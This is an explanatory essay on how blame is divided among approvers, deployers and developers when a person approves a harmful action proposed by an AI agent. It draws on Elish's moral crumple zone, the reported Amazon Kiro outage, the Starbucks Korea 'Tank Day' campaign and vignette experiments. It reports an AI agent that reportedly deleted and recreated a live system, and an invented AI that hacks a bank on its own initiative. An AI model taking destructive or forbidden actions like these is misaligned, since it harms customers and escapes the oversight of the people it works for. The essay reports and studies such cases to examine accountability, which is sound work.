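# Who gets blamed when a human approves a harmful action proposed by an AI agent

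## What approval, blame and error reporting mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending payments. Some of those actions can do irreversible damage, so organizations often require a person to approve them first. If an approved action causes harm, people may blame the approver, the organization that deployed the agent or the company that built it. Who gets blamed matters to the approver, and it may also affect whether colleagues later admit their own mistakes.

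In an invented case, a software company uses an AI agent to cut its storage bill. The agent proposes deleting a storage volume, with a note that it is unused. An engineer who has approved thirty similar requests since lunch clicks "approve". The volume held customer records, and there is no backup.

The engineer is the approver, the person whose consent the system needs before it carries out a proposed action. The engineer decided whether to approve the deletion and could have opened the volume to check its contents first. The software company is the deployer, which put the AI system to use and sets the approver's working conditions. It decided how many requests reached the engineer in an afternoon, whether the agent had permission to delete live data, and whether anyone kept backups. The developer is the company that designed and built the agent. It shaped how the agent came to classify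 a volume as unused and what appeared on the approval screen, including whether an irreversible deletion looked any different from a harmless one.

### Four meanings of "blame"

Blaming the engineer could mean saying that she helped cause the loss. She did, since the records would still exist if she had clicked "reject". But the deployer and the developer also helped cause it, and so did whoever put customer records on a volume without labelling it. Causal contribution in this sense is easy to establish, and many people usually share it.

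Moral responsibility requires more. Philosophers often analyse it through two conditions, control (the person could have acted otherwise) and knowledge (the person knew or should have known what was at stake). The engineer had some control. Whether she should have known what was at stake depends on what the screen showed her and how long she had to read it.

Employers decide workplace discipline, and in the example the employer is also the deployer. The company that set the approver's workload therefore judges her conduct under that workload, and she has no power to discipline the company. Legal liability depends on statutes, contracts and courts. The customers would probably sue the company they pay, whether or not it blames its engineer.

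If an engineer approves an AI agent's proposal to delete live data, she can lose her job and her employer can end up paying the customers, while the developer pays nothing because its contract limits its liability. This can happen even if most of the moral responsibility lies with the managers who gave the agent power over the data without a backup.

*Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished responsibility that comes with a role, responsibility for causing something, liability, and the capacity to answer for one's conduct. The role sense matters for approvers. Before anything goes wrong, a job description can already make someone responsible for checking. After an accident, people can easily go from "checking was her job" to "the loss was her fault".

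### People in the loop and on the loop

The engineer is a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot act until a person authorizes the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and may intervene, as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car. An approver leaves a record, under their own name, of authorizing the action, while a supervisor more often fails by not stepping in. Much of the older evidence about automation concerns supervisors, so it applies only partly to approvers.

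Writers use the term "human in the loop" differently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies it to anyone involved in a single algorithmic decision, including many people whom others would call "on the loop". Its definition deliberately does not require the person to be effective. One of its examples is Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which used an automated system to accuse claimants of fraud. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Among the accusations a human had reviewed, 44 percent were still wrong. The reviewers may have seen a different mix of cases, so the difference between the two rates is not a reliable measure of how much they reduced errors, but their review clearly did not ensure accuracy.

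Both arrangements are harder to apply to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers and regulators developed them for systems with identifiable moments when a person can step in, whereas an agent produces a stream of small actions. The paper's running example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing each item properly would use up the time the agent was supposed to save her, but if she looks only at the overall pattern, she learns of some harms after they have happened.

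She might also approve each item without really looking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can persist even when contradictory information is available. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied it in pilots of highly automated aircraft and distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the automation did not flag, from errors of commission, where people make a mistake by following the automation. Approving the deletion of a volume full of customer records would be an error of commission.

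Automation bias can occur even when AI help has a large overall benefit. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. An approver is usually right to trust a good system, but that trust makes the rare bad proposal harder to catch. Because her trust is usually justified, it is also harder to judge later whether she was careless.

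### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. On Elish's account, the person who takes the blame instead protects the reputation of the technology.

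She built the idea mainly on two accidents. The first was at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve jammed open on March 28, 1979, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking the system had too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, which had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that led to the accident but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

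The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up into a stall when he needed to push it down. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. French investigators cited training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew as well as the pilots' responses, but American news reports led with the pilots.

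Elish's explanation covers how regulators certify autopilots as well as careless journalism. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot hands over as designed and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left that can have failed. An approval button could put the person who clicks it in the same position when the screen displayed the agent's proposal and the software worked as its makers intended.

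Scapegoating means blaming a less powerful person in a way that shields those who had more control. Elish treats the moral crumple zone as more than scapegoating because scapegoating usually implies that someone chose whom to blame, while a crumple zone can arise by accident from the way designers and regulators divide up a system.

Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern and did not measure how common it is. She studies public perception, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. Neither the reactor operators nor the pilots were approving a machine's proposal. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. She suggests the press blamed the computer partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose,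 when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

In 2023 a French court cleared Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the 2009 crash, finding errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. On May 21, 2026, a Paris appeals court reversed that ruling, held the two companies solely culpable and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Both companies said they would appeal. Much of the press had blamed the pilots, so the appeals ruling shows that operators who become a crumple zone in news coverage need not become one in court. This doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about public perception.

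Other writers have stretched the term. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) applies it to rules that treat an AI agent as something that decides or understands, so that accountability shifts to the agent and no person is held accountable. This is nearly the opposite of Elish's worry that a person bears too much of the accountability.

An approver can take the blame without being a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human in the loop can legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly states that an accountable person needs both room for discretion and something to lose, and that people in moral crumple zones have only something to lose.

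### The argument from blame to silence

Two objections to blaming the approver are that it is unfair to her and that it makes everyone less safe. The second concerns incident reports, which staff file about an error, a harm or a near miss (an error that someone caught or that happened to cause no harm).

Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, an essay on how the online marketplace Etsy handles outages, sets the reasoning out as a cycle. Applied to approvers, it runs like this:

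1. Managers punish the approver. The essay counts shaming and retraining as well as formal penalties.
2. Colleagues see this, trust management less and become afraid.
3. They report fewer errors, and say less about the ones they cannot hide.
4. The organization learns less about how people really do the work and about the weaknesses in it.
5. The weaknesses stay in place and the harm happens again, perhaps to a different engineer.

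Any of these steps can fail. Colleagues may think the punishment was deserved and feel no fear. If nobody acts on reports, losing them does little harm.

The third step needs care with AI agents because the software can log every proposal and click. The deployer can see from the log that the engineer approved the deletion, even if she never reports it. But the log doesn't show what she expected to happen, what she assumed, or why approving made sense at the time, which is most of what the Etsy essay says she should report. Near misses are even easier to overlook. If an engineer almost approves a disastrous deletion but catches it at the last second, the log shows an ordinary rejection, and only she knows how close she came to approving it.

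Etsy's answer was the blameless review, a software industry practice of examining a failure without looking for someone to punish. The essay argues that engineers are still accountable, because they must give a detailed account of the failure and help fix the problem. It also uses the term "just culture", which in hospitals and aviation usually means a policy that treats honest mistakes, risky habits and recklessness differently, so that staff can report errors without fear of unfair punishment. The essay relies on reasoning and one company's experience, and gives no figures on whether reporting rose or outages fell.

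### The case for personal accountability

On the opposing view, a little fear of blame is useful because it makes approvers more careful before an accident happens. An approver who expects to be blamed for a bad decision has a reason to read the command, and a reason to refuse when thirty requests arrive in an afternoon. If being busy were always an excuse, approvers would have less reason to complain about the workload, and the approval step could become a formality.

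Experiments give mixed support to the idea that holding people accountable improves their performance with automated aids. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but that difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. When Mosier and colleagues held pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly, though pilots who already felt accountable performed differently from the others. A hiring study that BrainFacts describes found that reminding people of their responsibility for the final decision did not help.

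The evidence that accountability improves checking comes from students in a laboratory task, who do not risk losing their jobs, so it does not show that punishment improves checking. The two views can also both be right, because fear of punishment could make an approver more careful before approving an action and less candid afterwards. An organization would then need to know which effect is larger.

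The other half of the case is that people who have suffered harm are owed an answer from somebody, and a machine cannot give one in any way that satisfies justice. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable for this reason. Baum and colleagues go further and defend "strict moral answerability", under which the person who sets an agent's task and limits must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable in this sense does not have to mean being punished.

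After Airbus and Air France were convicted in 2026, Daniele Lamy, whose son died in the crash and who leads a victims' association, said that "justice has absolutely been done", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Nelson Faria Marinho, who also lost a son and heads a Brazilian association, remained unsatisfied, according to Newsday (2026). The duty to give victims an answer is a strong reason to hold someone accountable, but it does not by itself show that this should be the person who was nearest the controls.

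## How Amazon and Starbucks Korea explained failures involving AI

In December 2025 an AI agent at Amazon reportedly deleted a live system, using permissions that people at the company had granted in advance. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" and announced no punishment. In May 2026 seven people at Starbucks Korea approved a sales campaign whose planners had asked an AI system for ideas, and the campaign caused national outrage. Starbucks Korea's owner said the failure went beyond junior staff and dismissed the chief executive.

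### The December 2025 outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents computing services to other organizations. In July 2025 it launched Kiro, an AI agent for programmers that turns a request into a detailed specification and then into working code, as CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* explains. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and its own engineers use it, so the company was both developer and deployer. It also employed the engineers involved.

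On February 19, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service the previous December. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes the account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and software on which the service runs. Engineers often rebuild test environments from scratch because nobody depends on them, but customers were using this one.

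Amazon told CRN that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", which puts the engineer in the loop, and that users configure which actions it can take. But Amazon said the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports, citing the newspaper's sources, that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but their output did not go through the approval that human work usually would. One source said the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

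Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked anyone to authorize the deletion. An engineer may have clicked "yes", or may have set Kiro to proceed without asking. The second possibility fits the source's description better. Either way, the more important choices came earlier, when people at Amazon decided what the engineer's account could do and whether a second person had to check. The case offers little evidence about how carefully people read approval requests.

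In a reply published the next day, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the problem affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Both sides agree that an interruption happened in December, that engineers were using Kiro, and that someone's access was too broad. They also agree on a missing safeguard. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents, and Amazon lists the new requirement among its fixes. On the deletion itself, TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed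 nor denied it. The accounts differ on these points:

| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's action | Deleted and recreated the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool |
| Other incidents | At least one more outage involving Amazon's AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

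### What "user error" leaves open

A role here is a named set of permissions that a company assigns to people or programs. Amazon has not said who at the company defined the role, who assigned it, or who allowed Kiro to act with it. In a statement to The Register, quoted by PC Gamer, the company specified only "user (AWS employee) error". It has not said whether the "user" was the engineer who ran Kiro or the person who configured the role.

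Engineers at large companies seldom set the limits of their own access. Responding to the report, Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, questioned in TechTarget how much access AWS engineers have to live systems. Middleton said such extensive access should probably require peer review, with or without AI. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership also set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely, so an engineer who handed it a repair was doing what the company wanted.

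Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, arguing that a person or any other tool could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the error but objected that an AI agent did. The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. If experienced engineers with the same access would almost never delete a live system to fix a problem, then that access was safe enough for people but not for an agent, and AI was part of the cause. Outsiders can't test this because Amazon hasn't published what the engineers asked Kiro to fix or how often Kiro proposes such deletions.

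Amazon still has a good reason to focus on permissions. A company can restrict access quickly, which protects it from careless people as well as faulty agents. Building an agent that never picks a destructive option is much harder. But restricting access is the deployer's job, so this reasoning supports blaming the organization more than the engineer. Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer "user error" to "AI error", since it sells Kiro.

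Amazon's reply doesn't mention disciplining anyone, and neither do the accounts in Engadget, CRN, TechRadar and TechTarget. Companies rarely say publicly that they disciplined an unnamed engineer, so this omission is only weak evidence that nobody suffered consequences.

### The March 2026 outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes an outage on March 2 in which shoppers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in another outage on March 5.

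An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). That person may have been protecting the company's AI program or correcting a mistake.

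Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was closer to an approval than the Kiro outage was, because a person acted on an AI tool's advice. It was an error of commission, in the terms Mosier and colleagues used for pilots.

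Yet Amazon called the cause a user error "unrelated to AI". If a company classifies every mistake that passes through a person as human error, it will never find that AI caused harm when a human was in the loop. Amazon did accept some organizational fault in the same post, writing that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) and wrote in its own post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. Internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems. Under the reset, engineers need two reviews and must document their changes before deployment, according to NDTV. The denial and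 the documents are compatible if the extra reviews apply to all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI.

A rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on changes would shift blame up to them. After an outage, investigators would find a senior engineer's name on a change that she did not write and that an AI tool may have drafted. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* interpreted the reported rule as requiring senior engineers to filter the AI's output.

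Such a rule is reasonable because senior engineers usually know the systems better and can refuse a change more easily than a junior colleague under pressure to deliver. The Wharton School commentary *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect critical matters such as revenue. But AI tools also increase the number of changes that need review. If managers add a sign-off without giving reviewers more time, each reviewer is responsible for more changes and has less time to check each one.

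The same problem can arise with the peer review that AWS introduced after the Kiro outage. A colleague who approves a change to a live system could later share the blame for a deletion that an agent proposed. Amazon has not published what the colleagues see or how much time they have to review the change.

### How a blameless review would treat the Kiro outage

Google's reliability engineers also practise the blameless review that John Allspaw described in the Etsy essay. Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They then look for the conditions that made the action seem reasonable and assign named people to change them.

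In *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era*, Engelland (2026) explains the reasoning using safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between two stories of a failure. In the first story, investigators find the people closest to the mistake and punish them. In the second, they assume those people were acting rationally and ask why the action seemed sensible at the time.

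A blameless review of the Kiro outage would need to answer at least these questions:

- What did the engineers ask Kiro to do, and what did Kiro display before it deleted anything?
- Did they know that their permissions allowed it to delete a live system?
- Who set up the role, and why did they make it so broad?
- Why did AWS not already require a second person to check?

Amazon did not answer any of these questions publicly, but it may have answered all of them internally. Amazon says that in its long-standing Correction of Error process, teams review incidents together to learn from them, whether or not customers noticed. TechRadar reports that AWS produced an internal report on the outage but never released it. Amazon wrote its public reply to rebut a newspaper, so the reply is a poor basis for judging how the company investigates failures.

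The reply partly follows blameless practice. Amazon did not name the engineer, and the fix it describes, mandatory peer review, changes the organization's procedures. But Amazon gives a person's error as the cause, whereas a blameless review would look for the reasons behind that error. Other Amazon engineers who read the reply may conclude that if they let Kiro run unsupervised and it breaks something, the company will publicly call it an employee's mistake. That could make them slower to admit letting it run unsupervised, although no published evidence shows that it has.

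### The Starbucks Korea campaign

E-Mart, part of the Shinsegae retail group, owns most of Starbucks Korea. On May 18, 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a promotion called "Tank Day" for its "Tank" line of steel tumblers. May 18 is the anniversary of the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, which the military government suppressed with troops and tanks. According to Malay Mail (2026), official figures count 165 civilians killed and hundreds more who went missing or later died of their injuries.

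The promotion also used the slogan "Tak on the desk!" After the student activist Park Jong-chol died under police torture in 1987, the authorities claimed he had collapsed when an investigator struck a desk with a "tak" sound (Breen, 2026, *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?*). Many Koreans took the campaign as deliberate mockery. Starbucks Korea withdrew it, and weekly payments at the chain fell by 26.3 percent, according to Inside Retail (2026).

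#### What AI contributed

Employees told the company's investigators that they had asked AI for suggestions and had never thought of the anniversary. Engelland writes that the team asked an AI system for slogans and used one, but Malay Mail, reporting on the company's news conference, says it was unclear whether the team used the AI suggestions. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI wrote the slogan. The approvers were judging a proposal from their colleagues, not from an AI agent, so the case is useful mainly as an example of how a chain of approvals can fail and whom a company punishes afterwards.

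Engelland argues that the staff could have asked the same AI system to check the finished campaign, and that it would have identified the historical references at once. Engelland doesn't report testing this, but the check would have taken very little time.

#### How seven people approved it

The proposal went through four stages, from the person in charge to the team leader, the division head and the chief executive, according to Bizhankook's *Approved without even opening the attachment*. Seven people approved it, and none objected. The company found that some of them had signed off routinely without opening the attached design file. It had also skipped its usual legal review to launch faster. According to Oneindia, the company said weekly promotions and a heavy workload had led staff to approve the event without thorough checks.

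Even a careful approver might not have seen the slogan. According to Inside Retail's timeline, the team settled the name and date on April 15 and added the slogan on May 8, without reporting it to the planning executive or to management. An approver who opened the file in April could have noticed that "Tank Day" was set for May 18, but the slogan wasn't in the file yet. It is therefore fairer to blame the approvers for the name and date than for the slogan.

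Having seven approvers may also have made each one less careful, because each could assume the others were checking, though the company's findings don't establish whether this happened. The findings show that adding approvers is not enough if nobody has to look at the material, which is a reason for caution about Amazon's extra reviews.

#### Who lost their posts

The Asia Business Daily's *'Tank Day' Controversy on May 18... Yongjin Chung Dismisses Starbucks Korea CEO* reports that Shinsegae dismissed Son Jung-hyun, the chief executive of Starbucks Korea, and the executive who had planned the event on the day of the launch. The internal investigation began the next day. By May 26 the group had also removed five employees from their duties, according to Financial News' *Chung Yong-jin apologizes to the public over Starbucks 'Tank Day' controversy* (2026). The group said the head of the division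 would face consequences depending on the results of the investigation.

Shinsegae's chairman, Chung Yong-jin, bowed in apology and said, "I bear all responsibility for this matter." He was still chairman in August. The mayor of Gwangju, Kang Gi-jung, accused him of hiding behind his employees.

This only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone. The five employees were junior, but they had devised the campaign, and Starbucks Korea's chief executive, Son, was dismissed too. Son was the last approver in the chain, so the dismissal could have been a response to that approval or to the chief executive's general responsibility for the company, which would apply regardless of what Son had read. Shinsegae dismissed Son before it began the investigation, so it could not have relied on the findings about unopened files.

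The group said publicly that the case went "beyond a simple mistake by frontline staff" and exposed major flaws in its risk management. But executives also noted that two of the five employees were in their early 20s and three in their late 30s, and suggested that their historical awareness fell short of what society expected. That explanation shifts the blame back to junior staff and doesn't account for why none of the more senior approvers objected.

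Fortune (2026) reports that Starbucks Korea then decided to close every store early one afternoon so that employees could watch a recorded training session. Engelland criticizes the company for retraining some 24,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do with the campaign, and says the underlying problem remained. That last claim goes too far, since Herald Business reports that the company was also overhauling its marketing checks and that Chung and other executives would receive training. The new checks may not work, though, if approvers face the same weekly deadlines as before and go back to signing without reading.

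#### What the company could not find out

Three of the five employees refused to hand over their phones to the company's investigators, citing privacy. Partly for that reason, the investigators could not determine whether anyone had intended to mock the uprising. The refusals are consistent with the argument that punishment leads to silence, because Shinsegae had already dismissed two executives and announced discipline for other staff. But the employees may also have refused because they valued their privacy or had something to hide, and it is impossible to tell from this case which reason applied.

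Police began investigating whether anyone meant to insult the victims. They found shortcomings in the company's internal investigation and raided its headquarters on August 5, according to The Korea Times' *Police raid Starbucks Korea over controversial promotional event* (2026). If they find that someone did, much of the discussion of careless approval will matter less, because that person will have used the approval process to get a deliberate insult published.

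Amazon publicly blamed an employee but reported no penalty, while Shinsegae publicly blamed its own systems but penalized at least seven people. A company's explanation of a failure therefore doesn't reliably predict who will be penalized. Public anger is a likely reason for the difference. Amazon said no customers had asked about the Cost Explorer interruption, whereas South Korea's president condemned the Starbucks campaign and customers filmed themselves smashing the company's mugs.

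### Whom professionals and managers hold responsible

Engelland cites a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey in which 47 percent of respondents, the largest share, placed final responsibility for an AI-assisted error on the individual professional. A respondent could hold this view without wanting anyone dismissed.

Managers also disagree about who is to blame when AI fails, according to a Wharton study reported in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026). As companies give AI systems more autonomy, managers say it is unclear who should be responsible when something goes wrong. An approver who works for such a manager cannot know how much of the blame she is accepting when she approves an action.

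## Whom onlookers blame in experiments

Outsiders who judged Amazon's engineer or the Starbucks Korea team had to rely on incomplete facts, many of them from the companies. Psychologists avoid this problem by using invented accidents. They give volunteers a short story, called a vignette, that states who did what, and ask how much each party is to blame. Other volunteers read a version with one fact changed, so a difference in the average ratings shows how much that fact affects blame.

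### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments in Britain and the United States, with 50 participants in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

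Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on blame, how much each caused the loss, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. A participant could give both parties 100, so the ratings are not shares of a fixed total.

In the first experiment the AI received an average blame rating of 78.4 and Henry 45. The ratings for causing the loss followed the same pattern. The next two experiments varied who chose the crime and then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Average blame in those two experiments, rounded, was as follows:

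| What happened in the story | Henry | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Henry told the AI to hack the bank, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asked the AI for money, and it chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| Henry only mentioned his political plans and need for funds, and the AI chose both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told Henry to hack the bank, and he did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told Henry to make money, and he chose to hack the bank | 94 | 26 |

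When only one party chose the hack, participants blamed that party more. When Henry and the AI both took part knowingly, participants blamed Henry more, whether he gave the order or carried it out. They gave Henry 87 points of blame for carrying out an explicit order to hack the bank, but gave the AI only 47 for doing the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an instruction and an AI as closer to a tool, although they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had.

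Henry scored 49 even when he had only talked about his plans and hadn't asked for anything. A rating near 50 may therefore reflect little more than the character's presence in the story, and the differences between versions are more informative than the ratings.

Of these versions, the one in which the AI tells Henry to hack the bank most resembles a person approving an AI agent's proposal. In both, an AI system names a specific harmful action, and the harm happens because a person who could have refused goes along with it. But Henry also finds the security flaws and moves the money himself, whereas an approver clicks a button and the software carries out the action. The story also describes the AI as "rogue", and no employer has told Henry to work with it or set how fast he must work.

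Henry also knows that he is robbing a bank, whereas the engineer who approved the deletion of a storage volume believed that nobody was using it. Her knowledge was more like that of the Henry who asked for money with no idea that the AI would commit a crime (participants gave him 50), but her action was more like that of the Henry who obeyed the AI (they gave him 87). The experiments don't show which similarity would count for more.

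### Adding the developer to the story

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado returned to the version in which Henry asks for money and the AI chooses to hack the bank, but added a negligent developer. The developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said such testing could have predicted the failure. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2. Henry's blame rating was 36.4, compared with 49.7 in the version without a developer, while the AI's did not change significantly.

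This is weak evidence that adding a developer reduces the approver's blame. The drop in Henry's rating was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and his rating did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The new story also left out Henry's political campaign. He scored 45 in the first experiment, which had left it out too, so the developer may account for a drop of only about nine points. But the new story also had Henry go grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which should have raised his rating, so the developer's effect could be larger than it appears.

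The story in the fifth experiment left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame fell to 28.2, lower than with the negligent developer. Part of the reduction may therefore come simply from having more parties to blame. If so, an approver will be blamed less when the account of an accident lists everything that contributed to it than when it mentions only her and "the AI".

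When Henry had ordered the crime himself, a developer's misconduct did not reduce his blame. In this version, the developer released the AI despite knowing from tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. Participants gave the developer a blame rating of 78 and Henry 88, about the same as Henry received when the story had no developer.

### The nurse in the loop

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, tests approval more directly. In its story, a hospital uses an AI system to sort arriving patients by urgency. The system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of a nurse who operated the system, the IT staff who designed it, the board that commissioned it, and the AI itself.

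In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop (with no control once the system was running). Participants held her about equally responsible when she was in or on the loop, and much less responsible when she was out of it. The difference was more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Their rating of the AI was effectively the same in all three arrangements.

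These participants did not blame approvers more than supervisors. Evidence about how the public blames people who supervise machines may therefore apply to approvers better than one would expect from the difference between their tasks.

It is defensible to treat the two arrangements alike, as the participants did. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) presents a mathematical model of how much a person contributes to what they and a machine do together. In some set-ups, a person in the loop and a person on the loop contribute the same amount, if timing is ignored. But the model also implies that someone whose consent the system requires may contribute very little, for instance because she has no better information than the machine. The participants may therefore have blamed the nurse too much in both arrangements.

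*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. The other people and organizations associated with the AI received more blame when it was autonomous. A hospital that has a nurse supervise its AI may therefore protect its own reputation even if she can do little to catch errors, which is how Elish's moral crumple zone works.

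Professionals are sometimes blamed even when a machine makes the decisions. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* describes a survey about patients harmed in robotic surgery. When the surgeon made the main decisions, 48.9 percent of responses blamed the surgeon. When the robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63.4 percent blamed the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was again blamed most often, with 39.5 percent of responses, compared with 25.1 percent for the manufacturer and 21.3 percent for the hospital. Respondents may expect surgeons to take responsibility for their patients whatever the robot does.

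The second triage experiment, with 520 participants, also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the good version, the AI responded reliably to the considerations that the people involved would find decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. In the bad version, the system did not meet these requirements. Bad design raised the ratings of the IT staff and the board but had no detectable effect on the nurse's. The abstract calls the increases pronounced, but design explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3 percent in the board's.

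This result is less encouraging for approvers than the one with the negligent developer. Showing that the deployer chose or built a bad system may add blame for the deployer without reducing the nurse's. A negligent developer lowered Henry's rating, perhaps because he was a member of the public who had made a vague request, whereas the nurse had a duty to the patient and a formal role in the decision.

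### Mock jurors and doctors who use AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In each case, a radiologist had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

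AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the verdicts in the brain case:

| Situation | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

An approver who accepts a bad proposal is most like the radiologist who missed the bleeding when the AI missed it too. The verdict on that radiologist was not significantly different from the verdict on one who used no AI (p = 0.33), though the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from agreeing with the AI. The verdict was clearly worse when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed.

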